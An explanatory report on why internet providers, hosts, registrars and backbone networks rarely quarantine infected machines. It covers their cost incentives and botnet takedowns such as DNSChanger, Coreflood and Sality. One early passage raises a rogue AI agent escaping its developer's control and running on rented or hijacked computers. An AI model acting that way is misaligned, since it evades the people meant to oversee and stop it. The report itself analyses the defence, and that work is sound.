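# Why infrastructure operators hesitate to quarantine compromised machines

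## What quarantining a machine means and who can do it

In network security, quarantining a computer or other device means restricting its connection, or cutting it off entirely, so that it can do no harm. The machine is usually compromised, which means that someone other than its owner controls it, usually through malware (malicious software). Operators, the companies that run infrastructure others use, can quarantine machines. They include internet providers and hosting, cloud and domain name companies.

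Operators use this power sparingly. *Economics of Malware* (Van Eeten and Bauer, 2008), a study for the OECD based on 41 interviews across the industry, found that every internet provider interviewed suspended some connections. A committee of Britain's House of Lords had concluded in 2007 that providers could easily disconnect infected machines but had no incentive to do so, which the study found too simple. A provider typically isolated only tens of machines a day, or perhaps hundreds if it was large. A security officer at one large provider estimated that quarantining every infected customer would affect tens of thousands at any time. The same companies would have to act against a rogue AI agent (an AI system outside the control of its developer and of whoever deployed it), because it too would need computers to run on, whether rented or hijacked.

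### How someone else takes control

*Recommendations for the Remediation of Bots in ISP Networks* (Livingood, Mody and O'Reirdan, 2012) provides the standard definitions. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 6561. The document is only advisory, but M3AAWG, the industry's anti-abuse group, replaced its own guide with it. It defines a bot as a program that makes a system perform tasks automatically, or nearly so, under the command of a remote administrator, and a botnet as a "concerted network of bots capable of acting on instructions generated remotely".

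The program gets in through an unpatched flaw, a weak password or a malicious web page, or by tricking the user. It then contacts a command server, through which the botnet's controller orders the machine to send spam, flood a website with traffic until it fails, or relay a stranger's connection. The owner often notices nothing. In *The Economics of Cybersecurity*, Moore (2010) cites the Reactor Mailer botnet, which sent more than 180 billion spam messages a day at its peak, from at least 220,000 computers.

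The malware needs a numeric internet address, or a domain name that leads to one, to find its command server. Early botnets received commands over public chat systems and were easy to shut down once defenders found the server. Controllers adapted, and some botnets now pass commands from machine to machine, with no central server to seize. Others use "fast flux", in which a domain name points to a set of addresses that changes every few minutes, each belonging to a different compromised machine.

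### What each operator can see and cut

A home internet provider carries all of a household's traffic, so it can see which internet addresses the household contacts, how much data flows and often which domain names it looks up. It also knows the customer's name and telephone number. It can block one kind of traffic, one destination or the whole line, but it usually can't tell which device behind the home router is at fault. A few providers hold much of this power. *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues, 2010) logged 138 million addresses that connected between 2005 and 2008 to a spam trap, a mail domain set up only to catch spam. Ten providers accounted for about 30 percent of the addresses and fifty for more than half. Spam is an imperfect measure of infection, but that is unlikely to explain so much concentration.

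A hosting or cloud company owns the hardware its customers' servers run on. It sees the account, the payments and the traffic, and it can switch off a server or suspend the account. It can't easily tell whether the customer is a victim or the culprit, because a hijacked server and one rented for crime may send identical traffic. Some customers also resell hosting, which puts another company between the provider and the server's user. One provider told Van Eeten and Bauer about "mini ISPs" among its customers that sold cheap hosting, left servers unpatched and responded poorly to complaints, so other networks complained to the provider instead.

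The registrar, the company that sells a domain name, can see the registration record but not the traffic. It can suspend the name, which stops every machine that relies on it from finding the controller. According to *Botnet Mitigation and the Role of ISPs* (Asghari, 2010), suspension is the only remedy against fast flux, because blocking one address achieves nothing once the name points to another. But the registrar has to build a case first, may suspend a legitimate site by mistake, and has a very thin profit margin on domain names.

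Backbone networks carry traffic between other networks. They can "null-route" an address, meaning their routers discard everything sent to it. Starting in October 2025, the American backbone operator Lumen null-routed more than 550 command servers of the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets (The Hacker News, 2026). The botnets' controllers restored operations within hours, according to Security Affairs' *Lumen disrupts AISURU and Kimwolf botnet by blocking over 550 C2 servers*, and Lumen had to keep blocking new servers as they appeared. A backbone network has no account with the household at the far end and can't warn it, so the household's own provider has to isolate a single home machine.

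### The measures, from mildest to most severe

Livingood and colleagues describe most of the steps an internet provider can take, but they don't arrange them in a single sequence. The steps below are in rough order of severity.

1. Email notice. The provider writes to the customer and leaves the connection alone. The message may go to an address the customer never reads or end up in a spam folder. A bot with the customer's password can delete it. Criminals also imitate such notices to spread more malware.

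2. Blocking one port. A port is a numbered channel for one kind of traffic, and port 25 carries email between mail servers, so closing it stops a home machine from sending spam directly. "It costs nothing," an interviewee told Van Eeten and Bauer, yet his company took years to approve it because the business side feared annoying customers. The gain can be brief. In various cases van Eeten and colleagues saw spam return to its old volume within about a month, because the bots had switched to the provider's own mail servers.

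3. Blocking command servers. The provider discards traffic to known command servers. The customer's browsing carries on as before and the malware stays in place, without orders until it finds another server.

4. Leaky walled garden. A walled garden is an environment in which the provider controls what a subscriber can reach. The leaky kind allows everything except destinations the provider deems malicious, and puts a notice in front of the customer from time to time, for example on one web request in five. Someone who doesn't open a browser may stay in it without knowing.

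5. Strict walled garden. The customer reaches only a notice page and a short list of permitted sites, such as those offering security tools and software updates. This cuts the bot off from its controller and is very hard to overlook. It can also break an internet telephone call or an online game, on devices that have no browser to show the notice. The provider must then decide whether customers may release themselves or must first prove that the machine is clean.

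6. Full disconnection. The provider suspends the line or ends the contract. Livingood and colleagues place termination at the far end of the steps against customers who repeatedly fail or refuse to clean up, and make no technical recommendation, calling refusal a business issue. Moore would rule out disconnecting customers who cooperate, because people depend on the internet for basic services.

None of these steps removes the malware. Livingood and colleagues warn that the only way to be sure it is gone is generally to erase the drive and reinstall everything, and that even this fails with some malware. The owner of an infected games console or smart appliance may be unable to repair it at all.

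### How an operator learns of an infection

Some providers look for infections in their own traffic, but more often they learn of them from outside. *Let Me Out!* (Çetin, Altena and colleagues, 2018), a study of one European provider's quarantine network, describes the usual route. An outside body sends the operator an abuse feed, a regular list of suspect addresses for which that operator is responsible. In this study, the sender was the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group. Many entries in the feed come from sinkholes, servers run by defenders to which compromised machines are redirected. When a machine contacts a sinkhole for orders, the sinkhole records the machine's address and the time.

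The entry then goes to the provider's abuse desk, which handles reports of misuse, or to software that sorts the reports. The staff or software check it against a policy based on how trustworthy the source is, how recent the report is, and what type of customer is involved. If it passes, they look up who was using the address at the reported time. The time matters because many providers assign addresses for short periods, so the address may have belonged to another household a day earlier. Only the internet provider can make this match, according to *Modeling Internet-Scale Policies for Cleaning up Malware* (2012), so a researcher who finds an infected machine can't warn its owner directly. Livingood and colleagues advise providers to keep their assignment records long enough to make the match, but no longer, to protect privacy.

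Even a correct match identifies only a connection, not the infected machine. A dozen devices in a household or 500 people in an office may share one address, and a provider that quarantines it cuts them all off. Livingood and colleagues recommend combining several pieces of evidence before acting, but concede that the bot may do its damage while the provider waits for confirmation.

The feeds also miss many infected machines. Most of the providers Van Eeten and Bauer interviewed thought that only a small share of those on their networks ever appeared in a report. One called this "the two percent rule". Some European providers could do little to find the rest themselves, because their lawyers read privacy law as limiting what staff could monitor. They relied on reports from other networks about what was happening on theirs.

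### Who bears the harm and who pays

A compromised machine mostly harms people who aren't customers of the provider that connects it, such as those who receive its spam or whose websites it floods. Economists call this a negative externality, a harm that falls on people outside the decision that produces it. Van Eeten and colleagues stress that the provider isn't the source of the externality. However, the provider would have to pay to stop it.

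Some of the harm does come back to the provider. The extra traffic may put little strain on its network. Several of the interviewees had spare capacity and hardly mentioned the cost, though an expert on internet traffic thought they were overlooking it because security staff never see the infrastructure bill. Blacklisting did affect them. Mail servers around the world consult lists of addresses known for spam and refuse mail from them. A security expert told Van Eeten and Bauer that a listing of one customer's address has "exactly zero impact on the ISP", but a listing of the provider's own mail servers can block email from many customers. At one medium-sized provider, fraudsters opened more than a thousand email accounts and sent spam from them. The mail servers were blacklisted, and the call centre took 30,000 calls from customers whose email no longer arrived. The company then spent millions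 on monitoring equipment and began blocking port 25.

Relations with other networks matter too. Security staff at different companies rely on personal contacts to get abuse stopped quickly, and a provider that ignores complaints loses that goodwill. Providers may also threaten each other, and one interviewee described warning others that their traffic would be null-routed unless they removed an offender. Networks may end direct interconnection with the worst providers, which then have to pay more to have their traffic carried.

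The costs of acting come sooner and are easier to count. Quarantine leads to both incoming and outgoing support calls, which one medium-sized provider said cost an average of EUR 8 and EUR 16 respectively. Other providers confirmed the range. A customer who loses the connection may leave, and winning a replacement is expensive. Some providers didn't advertise their quarantine policies for fear of putting off new customers. The cost of liability is harder to estimate. Some legal experts told Van Eeten and Bauer that the feared risks didn't exist, but company lawyers who found the law ambiguous chose caution.

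### The decision rule

One inequality gathers these pressures. An operator gains from quarantining a machine only if

*b* > *s* + *pV* + *fL*

Here *b* is the operator's own savings from fewer complaints and a lower risk of blacklisting, and *s* is the cost of support. The customer leaves with probability *p*, in which case the operator loses future profit *V*. The quarantine is a mistake with probability *f*, and a mistake costs the operator *L*, including any legal claim.

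With one outgoing and one incoming call at the prices above, *s* is EUR 24. The other figures are invented for illustration. If the customer is worth EUR 200 in future profit and has a 5 percent chance of leaving, *pV* is EUR 10. If one quarantine in a hundred is a mistake and a mistake costs EUR 500, *fL* is EUR 5. The right-hand side is then EUR 39. If a machine's only effect on the provider is a blacklisted home address, *b* is close to zero, so the provider does not quarantine it.

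The answer changes when there is a risk of a larger listing. If the listing led to 30,000 calls at EUR 8 each, the calls would cost EUR 240,000. If cleaning up 1,000 machines would prevent that listing, *b* averages EUR 240 per machine and quarantine easily pays for itself. This fits what the interviewees described. Several providers acted only once a customer's infection crossed some threshold. Spam and flooding attacks got their attention, but spyware, which quietly copies the owner's data, did not.

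Now let *H* stand for the harm that quarantine would spare everyone other than the operator. It appears nowhere in the inequality. Whether *H* is EUR 5 or EUR 5,000, the provider's sum gives the same answer. A test for society as a whole would look roughly like this:

*b* + *H* > *s* + *c* + *fL*

The new term *c* is the disruption to the customer, which the provider counts only to the extent that it leads to calls or a cancelled contract. The term *pV* is gone because a customer who switches takes the profit to a rival, so society loses little. The provider therefore leaves out a benefit to society and counts a loss that society mostly doesn't bear. Quarantine still may not be worthwhile if the machine is nearly idle, because *H* may then be smaller than *c*. Van Eeten and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim providers should contact every infected customer.

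Few providers calculate any of this. They "drive by the seat of their pants", as one insider told Van Eeten and Bauer, whose interviews record what companies said about themselves in 2007. The inequality models the pressures on providers, and its terms can change. One security officer said that a walled garden had cost "a server or two" and reduced calls because customers could fix the problem themselves, which lowers *s*. According to Moore, Dutch and Australian providers agreed to act together partly to calm the fear that customers would switch, which is *p*. Still, the scale of action stayed small. One provider with over four million customers contacted about 1,000 of them a month, although Van Eeten and colleagues estimated that its network had between 40,000 and 200,000 infected machines.

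The balance also differs by type of operator. A hosting company may have a business customer whose *V* is many times a household's. A registrar earns so little on a domain name that investigating one complaint can cost more than the sale brought in. For a backbone network that null-routes a command server, *s* and *pV* are probably close to zero, because it has no subscriber to deal with or lose.

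## Takedowns that left the machines infected: DNSChanger, Coreflood and Sality

A takedown cuts a botnet's controller off from the compromised machines, usually by seizing command servers or domain names. The harm to outsiders can stop at once, and providers don't have to quarantine customers, so they avoid the cost of support calls and lost subscribers. But the malware stays on the machines. Kepner, Bernays and colleagues, in an analysis of botnet defence, count repairing infected machines among the usual steps of a takedown, a process that takes months or years. Repair depends on the owners and their providers, and for the DNSChanger malware it was still unfinished eight months after the arrests.

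### DNSChanger and the substitute servers

A computer finds the numeric address behind a website's name by sending the name to a Domain Name System (DNS) server, which the user's internet provider normally runs. From 2007 to 2011, DNSChanger made infected computers send these look-ups to servers that a group of criminals ran under the company name Rove Digital. The group could return a false address, for example to send a search to a page that earned it advertising fees. M3AAWG (2013) put the profit at $14 million.

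On 8 November 2011, the FBI, NASA's inspector general and Estonian police arrested several members of the group (US-CERT, *DNSChanger Malware*, 2012). The FBI said the malware had infected about four million computers in more than 100 countries, including about 500,000 in the United States (CircleID, *Mega International DNS Malware Operation Dismantled, Reports FBI*).

Switching off the criminals' servers, the obvious next step, would have left the infected computers sending look-ups to addresses that no longer replied. Their connections would still have worked, but they could not have found websites by name, so the internet would have seemed broken to their owners. Virus Bulletin's *'Largest takedown ever' sees six arrested* (2011) warned that this would have put millions of people offline and severely strained the providers' help desks.

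A federal court in New York therefore let the Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), a small non-profit that writes DNS software, run legitimate servers at the criminals' old addresses for 120 days. Its founder, Paul Vixie, installed them overnight and described the work in CircleID's *DNS Changer*. He spent a couple of hours working out how the criminals had wired their equipment, then moved the victims to the new servers in groups, finishing at seven in the morning without the victims noticing.

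The substitute servers logged the source of each look-up, and organisations such as Shadowserver passed the addresses to the providers responsible, as Fried (2012) explained to a mailing list of network operators. Nobody asked the providers to disconnect anyone. The evidence was unusually good, because a look-up sent to one of these servers was close to proof that something on the line was infected or misconfigured. Providers therefore had little reason to fear quarantining an innocent customer. Even so, Fried reported that some built walled gardens, some warned customers aggressively, some only redirected the look-ups to their own servers, and some did nothing.

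By early February 2012 more than three million PCs were still infected, according to Krebs on Security (2012). The order was due to expire on 8 March, but on 5 March Judge Denise Cote extended it to 9 July and told ISC to report in May on how many computers were still using the servers (Nextgov, *Court extends life support to corrupted government computers*, 2012). In its request for the extension, the government gave an average of 430,000 infected addresses over the preceding month (The Hacker News, *FBI get 4 more months to fight with DNSChanger*, 2012). The last counts are in Route Fifty's *DNSChanger servers shut down, Internet survives* (2012).

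| Date | Infected | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 to November 2011 | About 4 million computers in total | CircleID |
| Early February 2012 | More than 3 million PCs | Krebs on Security |
| Month before the March extension | 430,000 addresses on average | The Hacker News |
| Late June 2012 | More than 300,000 addresses, about 70,000 in the US | Route Fifty |
| 8 July 2012 | About 211,000 addresses, about 42,000 in the US | Route Fifty |

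These figures don't all measure the same thing. The four million seems to cover every computer infected since 2007, whereas Vixie put the number of victims at about half a million. The three million reported for February is hard to reconcile with the servers' logs, because it would mean about seven infected machines behind every address. Counting addresses does understate the number of machines when several share one, but probably not by that much.

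Vixie blamed the slow clean-up partly on the work involved. At first the only sure fix was to reinstall Windows, which most people were unwilling to do. The malware had also changed the settings of many home routers, so a household with no infected computers could still depend on the substitute servers, and few owners knew how to check a router. He thought people had heard so many security warnings that they ignored them all. He saw the same indifference among owners of machines infected with the Conficker worm. Language was another obstacle. Google (2012) found that English was the first language of only half the affected users, and in May it began warning more than 500,000 of them in their own languages.

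The substitute servers may have slowed the cleanup. A reader commenting on Krebs on Security's *Half of Fortune 500s, US Govt. Still Infected with DNSChanger Trojan* (2012) pointed out that people who can't browse the web tend to call the help desk, whereas these victims had no symptom to complain about. The counts give this some support. The number of addresses fell by about 30 percent between February and late June, then by about another 30 percent in the short time before the deadline. However, news outlets were by then warning of a mass shutdown, so the deadline may have worked as much through publicity as through the threat itself. Large companies, which had staff to fix such problems, did better than the overall count. The share of Fortune 500 companies with at least one infection fell from half in February to 12 percent by July, according to Computerwoche's *ISPs credited with dampening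 DNSChanger's impact*.

ISC's servers went offline at 12:01 a.m. on 9 July, and there was no mass outage. Verizon put its infected customers, of whom there were as many as 10,000, in what it called a "soft-walled garden", where a page told them of the problem and offered instructions or 30 days of free technical support. AT&T chose to run its own substitute servers until the end of the year to give customers a "seamless experience", and CenturyLink and Cox also rerouted their customers (Kerner, 2012, *U.S. Internet Providers Continuing to Deliver DNS Changer DNS Services*). *DNSChanger Wrap Up* (Sean, 2012), from the security company F-Secure, reported only a couple of support calls from the company's customers. It is unclear how many people lost their connection.

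Ignoring a spam bot costs a provider almost nothing, but a provider that ignored DNSChanger risked a call from every affected customer on the same morning. At the EUR 8 per incoming call that Van Eeten and Bauer recorded, calls from Verizon's 10,000 affected customers would have cost EUR 80,000. This gave providers enough reason to act, but not to clean the infected machines, because a substitute server prevented the calls just as well.

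Vixie anticipated this in March. He did not object to a provider deliberately breaking the connections in small batches so that owners would call for help. He opposed a permanent service, and wrote that society was "much better at strategies for coping than we are at strategies for remediation". He also feared that another gang could offer a replacement for ISC's servers and recapture many of the machines.

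Wei Meng and Ruian Duan at Georgia Tech compared clean-up rates that major providers had supplied anonymously, using a provider that did nothing as the baseline, according to M3AAWG. The methods that worked best included telephone calls, notices on bills and redirection to a special web page, all of which are harder to overlook than an email. But providers chose their own methods, so those that telephoned customers may have been more diligent in other ways too.

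### Coreflood and the stop command

Coreflood, which the US authorities took down earlier in 2011, posed a different problem. Shutting down its servers would not have cut off its victims' internet access, but the malware would have kept running and looking for instructions. It recorded keystrokes to steal financial details and passwords, and by 2010 it had infected more than two million computers, according to *Exploring Law Enforcement Hacking as a Tool Against Transnational Cyber Crime* (Wilde and Landi, 2024).

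The Department of Justice obtained search warrants for command servers in five states and a warrant to seize 29 domain names. It also sued thirteen unnamed defendants, and a federal judge granted a temporary restraining order that let the department replace the criminals' servers with its own. When an infected computer made contact, the substitute server sent back a command that shut the malware down. The department called these measures the first of their kind in the United States.

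Stopping malware of this sort doesn't delete it. It normally starts again whenever the computer restarts, so the stop command has to be sent again each time, and the protection lasts only as long as someone keeps the substitute server running.

Deleting Coreflood would have removed it permanently, but it means changing files on someone else's computer, which requires the owner's consent or a warrant. At the time, with very few exceptions, a US judge could issue a warrant only for devices in the judge's own district. Coreflood's victims were all over the country, and investigators often can't tell where an infected machine is until they have reached it. Asking owners for consent was therefore the practical option, though it was slow.

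Wilde and Landi note that privacy activists were sceptical even of the stop command, although the department assured the court that it would neither harm the computers nor give the government access to data on them. Providers were again asked only to help notify customers. Wilde and Landi do not say how many machines remained infected with Coreflood.

### Removal under warrant

The rule about districts changed at the end of 2016, after a case unrelated to botnets. In 2015 the FBI seized a server in North Carolina that hosted child abuse images, kept it running for two weeks and used it to plant tracing software on the devices of more than 1,300 visitors. Some defendants successfully argued that the warrant was invalid outside the issuing judge's district. The Department of Justice then lobbied for an amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. One warrant can now cover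 any number of devices if their users have hidden their location by technical means, or if the victims are in at least five judicial districts.

The FBI soon moved from stopping malware to removing it. In January 2021, authorities in several countries took over the servers of Emotet, a botnet that criminals rented as a way into other people's networks. They replaced the malware on victims' computers with a file of their own, which disconnected the computers from the botnet and blocked further infections. Warrants under Rule 41 covered the machines in the United States.

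Later that year the FBI obtained a warrant to delete web shells from servers running Microsoft Exchange, an email system. Web shells are small programs that let an intruder return and give commands, and a Chinese group had left them on many Exchange servers. Microsoft had already published a fix for the flaw that let the group in, but many owners hadn't installed it. The FBI deleted the web shells and told the owners afterwards. This didn't repair the flaw, so an owner who still didn't install the fix could be compromised again.

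In 2022 the FBI deleted the Cyclops Blink malware from devices in a botnet linked to Russian military intelligence. It also blocked remote access to the devices' administrative controls until the owners restored it. The FBI used similar methods in the winter of 2023–24 against the KV botnet, a network of home routers that the Chinese group Volt Typhoon had taken over. Wilde and Landi connect that operation with a long-running Chinese effort to place malware in critical infrastructure in case of war.

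In August 2023 the FBI deleted the Qakbot malware from victims' computers. Shadowserver's *News & Insights* reports more than 700,000 infections in 230 countries, but that figure comes from the criminals' database and covers four years, so it doesn't show how many machines the FBI cleaned.

The FBI reached all these machines itself, so no provider had to find the customer, handle the support call or risk losing the account. This avoids most of the burdens that make operators hesitate to quarantine machines, which may be the method's main attraction.

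One safeguard is that a judge must approve the search in advance. Before the Exchange operation, an outside expert also checked that the removal would not disrupt the servers' legitimate functions. In the Emotet case, the Department of Justice said the file would not collect or change data beyond the scope of the operation. Department guidelines also say that investigators should not use a warrant where less intrusive means exist, but they make a broad exception for when investigators must act at once to prevent injury to people or property.

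Critics cited by Wilde and Landi object mainly to the legal basis. A criminal warrant exists to gather evidence for a prosecution, and some of these operations never had a prospective defendant. One critic says they stretch the idea of a warrant "beyond recognition". Rule 41 is also a rule of procedure that Congress never passed as a law, so a court might decide that it can't support removals. The practical objections are that the owner usually learns of the operation only after it is over, too late to object, and that it is unclear whether the government would have to pay if the removal broke something.

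Defenders of the Exchange operation compare it to finding armed bombs on private land, where the police would not wait for each landowner's permission. The comparison is fair in that the web shells put others at risk and the servers' owners often couldn't see them. It is a weaker justification for such operations in general, because many compromised machines do only minor harm, and it would be hard to argue that the FBI had no time to ask their owners.

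Removal also has limits that a better law wouldn't fix. A US warrant has no clear authority over a machine in another country, and the FBI may not know a machine's location until after entering it. The criminals can also rebuild. Emotet's operators took almost a year to do so, and European officials who had expected them back within months counted that as a success.

### Sality: a network with no central server

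The Sality botnet survived for 23 years largely because it had no server to seize. It began in 2003 as a virus that spread when people copied infected program files between computers, and later became a peer-to-peer network, in which the infected machines pass commands and new malware to one another. In recent years it mainly distributed a program that replaces cryptocurrency addresses copied to a computer's clipboard with the operator's own. The operator stole at least $150,000 this way, according to CrowdStrike, the security company that planned the technical side of the takedown.

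The attack of 31 August 2026 targeted how the infected machines found each other. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) and Martin's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (2026) describe the method.

1. Each infected machine keeps a list of "super peers", infected machines that others can reach directly from the internet and that relay commands and malware.
2. The machines keep these lists up to date by exchanging information. CrowdStrike worked out the protocol and fed false information into the exchange.
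3. The infected machines dropped the genuine super peers from their lists and added sinkholes that the defenders ran.
4. Once a machine's list held only sinkholes, it had no route back to the rest of the botnet, and the operator could no longer send it anything.

Infected machines could also fetch new malware from certain websites. US agencies seized the domain names of some of these sites, and Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against others. Otherwise the operator might have used the sites to regain control of the machines.

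The operation cut off more than 15,000 machines. A few days later, *Sality Botnet Disrupted, but Infected PCs Still Need Cleanup* (Smith) reported that CrowdStrike's count was by then more than 33,000. According to *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (The Sofia Globe, 2026), Europol said that the operator had controlled up to a million machines at the botnet's peak, and that investigators had linked more than 11 million addresses to it over the years. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) counted those addresses as 11 million infected devices, which is probably far too many because a single machine may use dozens of addresses over the years.

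CrowdStrike did not remove Sality from any of these computers. The malware stays active, so a machine with the clipboard program may keep diverting payments even though nobody can send it new orders. According to the Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*, Shadowserver is working with internet providers and national response teams to find the infected machines and help notify their owners. As with DNSChanger, the authorities mention notification and repair in their announcement but not disconnection. Providers now have even less reason to act, because a machine that receives no orders is unlikely to get anyone blacklisted.

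The operator is still free. CrowdStrike believes the group works from Bashkortostan in Russia. According to Kapko, the company considers the botnet beyond recovery, but Martin notes that the operator may try to build another.

### NetNut and XCPE: proxies inside television boxes

Two other operations in 2026 involved far more machines than Sality, most of them cheap devices that their owners wouldn't think of as computers. In July the FBI and Google moved against NetNut, a residential proxy service, which sends its clients' traffic through ordinary homes. *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026) reported that NetNut used more than two million devices, mainly smart TVs and streaming boxes running Android. Google counted 316 separate groups of attackers using it in one week in June.

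The FBI seized hundreds of domain names. Google disabled the Google accounts that NetNut had used to send commands, and set Android's built-in security software to warn users and disable apps containing NetNut's code. Google said this had reduced the pool of available devices by millions. Google was acting as an operator here, but closing these accounts was an easier decision than quarantining a household, because the accounts belonged to the abuser and closing them did not interrupt anyone's television.

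Google acted again in November, against XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android television boxes. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reported that Google used legal action to take down its domains and servers. Google estimated that this would also cut off at least ten million other compromised devices, and noted that the proxy and advertising-fraud businesses that used XCPE also spread their software in other ways. Ben Brundage, whose company Synthient tracks proxy services, called the 1.3 million figure "highly conservative".

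Both operations targeted the controllers, as did the March 2026 takedown of the Aisuru botnet. Neither account mentions asking internet providers to disconnect the affected homes, or gives the number of devices still infected. The number of XCPE infections may stay high for years. Google concluded that the malware came from the boxes' manufacturer, Videostrong, which had arranged for it to load when a customer first switched the box on. Google has since closed the loophole that allowed this and cut its ties with the company. But the usual advice to erase an infected device and reinstall its software works only if the manufacturer's version is clean, and owners of these boxes may have no clean version to reinstall.

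## National clean-up schemes and the Conficker worm

A takedown leaves the malware on people's machines, and from 2006 several countries tried to organise its removal. Until then, policy had mostly urged owners to protect themselves (Internet Governance Project, 2010). The new schemes relied on internet providers, which alone can match an infected IP address to a customer. The OECD's *Proactive Policy Measures by Internet Service Providers against Botnets* describes the common design, in which providers tell customers that their computers are compromised and encourage them to fix the problem.

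### How the schemes worked

Japan was the first country to start such a scheme. In 2006 it began a five-year project called the Cyber Clean Center, with two ministries on the steering committee, according to the industry group APWG (2013). Internet providers joined voluntarily and received data that helped them identify infected customers. A programme called ACTIVE later replaced the project. In 2019 Japan added NOTICE, in which a government research institute tests devices such as routers and cameras for easily guessed passwords, and providers warn the owners.

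In Germany the internet industry association, eco, opened a help centre called botfrei ("bot-free") in September 2010, and the government paid part of the cost. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that the centre identified infected users, warned them through their internet providers, and offered free removal tools, a forum and a call centre. By December eco had counted 100,000 cleaned PCs, according to CircleID's *eco* (2010). Slides by eco's Thorsten Kraft show that one of the tools scanned 17,804 computers in March 2012 and found malware on 39 percent of them. People who suspect an infection are the most likely to run such a tool, so this figure is not a reliable estimate of the infection rate among German computers in general.

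Australia's iCode, a voluntary code that the Internet Industry Association wrote with the government, took effect in December 2010. By 2013, 34 internet providers with about 90 percent of home users had signed it, according to the Australian Government's *icode Review* (2013). Signatories had to choose at least one action each for education, detection, action and reporting. Subscribing to the communications regulator's free daily abuse feed met the detection requirement. When a provider found an infected customer, it could satisfy the code with an email alone, or it could telephone, reset the customer's password to prompt a call, restrict outgoing email, or temporarily quarantine the connection.

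The code also didn't say when a provider had to act. About a third of the providers the regulator interviewed acted only on a weekly list of addresses that had appeared in the daily feed at least ten times in a fortnight. Many customers' addresses change too often to meet that threshold, so the list held fewer than 5 percent of the infections in the daily feed. In a survey, only 10 percent of internet users said their provider had ever contacted them about a specific security problem.

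The United States followed in March 2012 with the *U.S. Anti-Bot Code of Conduct (ABCs) for Internet Service Providers (ISPs)* (2012), another voluntary code, from CSRIC, a council that advises the telecoms regulator. Its backers expected it to cover 51 percent of American homes with broadband. In the Netherlands, providers with over 90 percent of the market had already agreed to tackle botnets on their own networks, and said they quarantined some customers. Nine of them later helped set up AbuseHUB, which collects abuse feeds and passes them on. The Ministry of Economic Affairs paid part of the cost.

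Notifying customers was therefore the usual minimum. Australia's code allowed quarantine and some Dutch providers practised it, but providers joined all these schemes voluntarily, so no scheme could force them to disconnect anyone. The Cyber Clean Center has ended. The main evaluations of the other schemes stop in 2016, so they don't show which schemes still run in 2026.

### How far providers in the same country differ

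These schemes assume that providers can do something about infections. Van Eeten and colleagues tested that assumption in their spam-trap study, which the OECD published in 2010 alongside a conference paper. They identified the network each of the 138 million addresses belonged to when its spam arrived, then matched the networks by hand to 200 providers in 40 countries, using old registration records and market data.

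Those 200 providers accounted for 63 to 69 percent of the world's spam-sending addresses in each year from 2005 to 2008. MarkJ (2010), in *OECD Study Nudges World Broadband ISPs to Crackdown on Botnets and SPAM*, reports a range of 60 to 74 percent from the OECD version, which runs to 2009. The 150 providers outside the top fifty contributed only eight percentage points of that. A government that wants to reduce infections can therefore start with a few dozen large, well-known companies rather than the thousands of small ones that are hard to find.

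Among providers of similar size, the number of infected addresses often varied a hundredfold, and it varied at least tenfold even within a single country, such as Germany or the United States. The list of the 50 providers with the most infected addresses also changed little, with 34 providers appearing on it in all four years.

Van Eeten and colleagues conclude that providers can choose how much they do about infections. Companies in one country work under the same laws and pay similar wages to support staff, yet providers of the same size had quite different numbers of infections. Lack of money did not seem to explain neglect either, since revenue per customer was unrelated to infection rates. Large providers had slightly fewer infections per subscriber than small ones, perhaps because their size had forced them to automate.

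The inference is weakened because the study measured infections rather than providers' efforts. One provider may have more careful customers than another, or more business customers. Address counts can also mislead when one network changes its customers' addresses daily and another keeps them the same for months. The researchers checked for this by repeating the analysis with daily averages and spam volume, and found the same patterns. Blocking port 25 makes a provider look cleaner than it is, though blocking the port is itself a decision by the provider. Differences in customers and counting methods probably can't explain all of a tenfold gap, but the study can't show how much of it comes from the providers' own decisions.

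### Six years of Conficker

Conficker made it possible to test the national schemes. The worm appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just fixed, and later through USB sticks and weak passwords on shared folders. It switched off Windows updates and popular security software. Every day the infected machines tried to contact 250 newly generated domain names, and the controllers needed to register only one of them to send orders. An industry group registered or blocked the names in advance, and kept up when a new version of the worm raised the number to 50,000 a day. The controllers largely lost control of the botnet in 2009 and abandoned it, but nearly a million machines were still infected six years after the outbreak.

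Conficker provides unusually good evidence on clean-up. In most botnets the number of infected machines depends on both the attackers and the defenders, but Conficker's attackers had gone, so the decline mostly reflects clean-up. Asghari and colleagues analysed its sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014 for 62 countries.

The researchers first had to make the countries' infection counts comparable. A German customer's IP address typically changed every 24 hours, whereas a Dutch customer might keep one for months, so counting addresses weekly would have greatly overstated Germany's infections. They used the average number of addresses per hour instead, which misses computers that are switched off but rarely counts a machine twice. They then discarded the readings most distorted by sinkhole failures and divided each country's count by its number of broadband subscribers.

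Next they fitted a curve to each country. Up to the peak, at time *t*ₚ, the number of infected machines follows

*K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *K* is the ceiling, *r* the growth rate and *t*₀ the midpoint of the growth. After the peak it follows

*H* · e^(−*γ*(*t* − *t*ₚ))

where *H* is the height of the peak and *γ* is the rate of decline per week. The curves fitted closely in every country. The median *γ* was 0.009, which means that the botnet shrank by 37 percent a year and took about a year and a half to halve. The slowest countries managed about 23 percent a year and the fastest more than 50.

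Countries with national schemes didn't stand out on the rate of decline (*γ*), the speed of growth or the height of the peak. If the schemes worked, *γ* should have been higher in those countries. A test comparing *γ* in countries with and without a scheme gave a p-value of 0.54, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about half the time even if the schemes made no difference.

A country's rate of software piracy and its score on an index of technological development mattered much more. Together, they explained 78 percent of the variation in peak infections, after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. Countries with high piracy had peaks about 5.5 times as high as those with low piracy. One likely reason is that people with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates, for fear that an update will disable the copy. In many countries,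 the botnet shrank more slowly than the market share of the old Windows versions it infected. The owners of infected machines were apparently slower than most people to replace or upgrade their computers, and warnings seem to have rarely reached them or led them to act.

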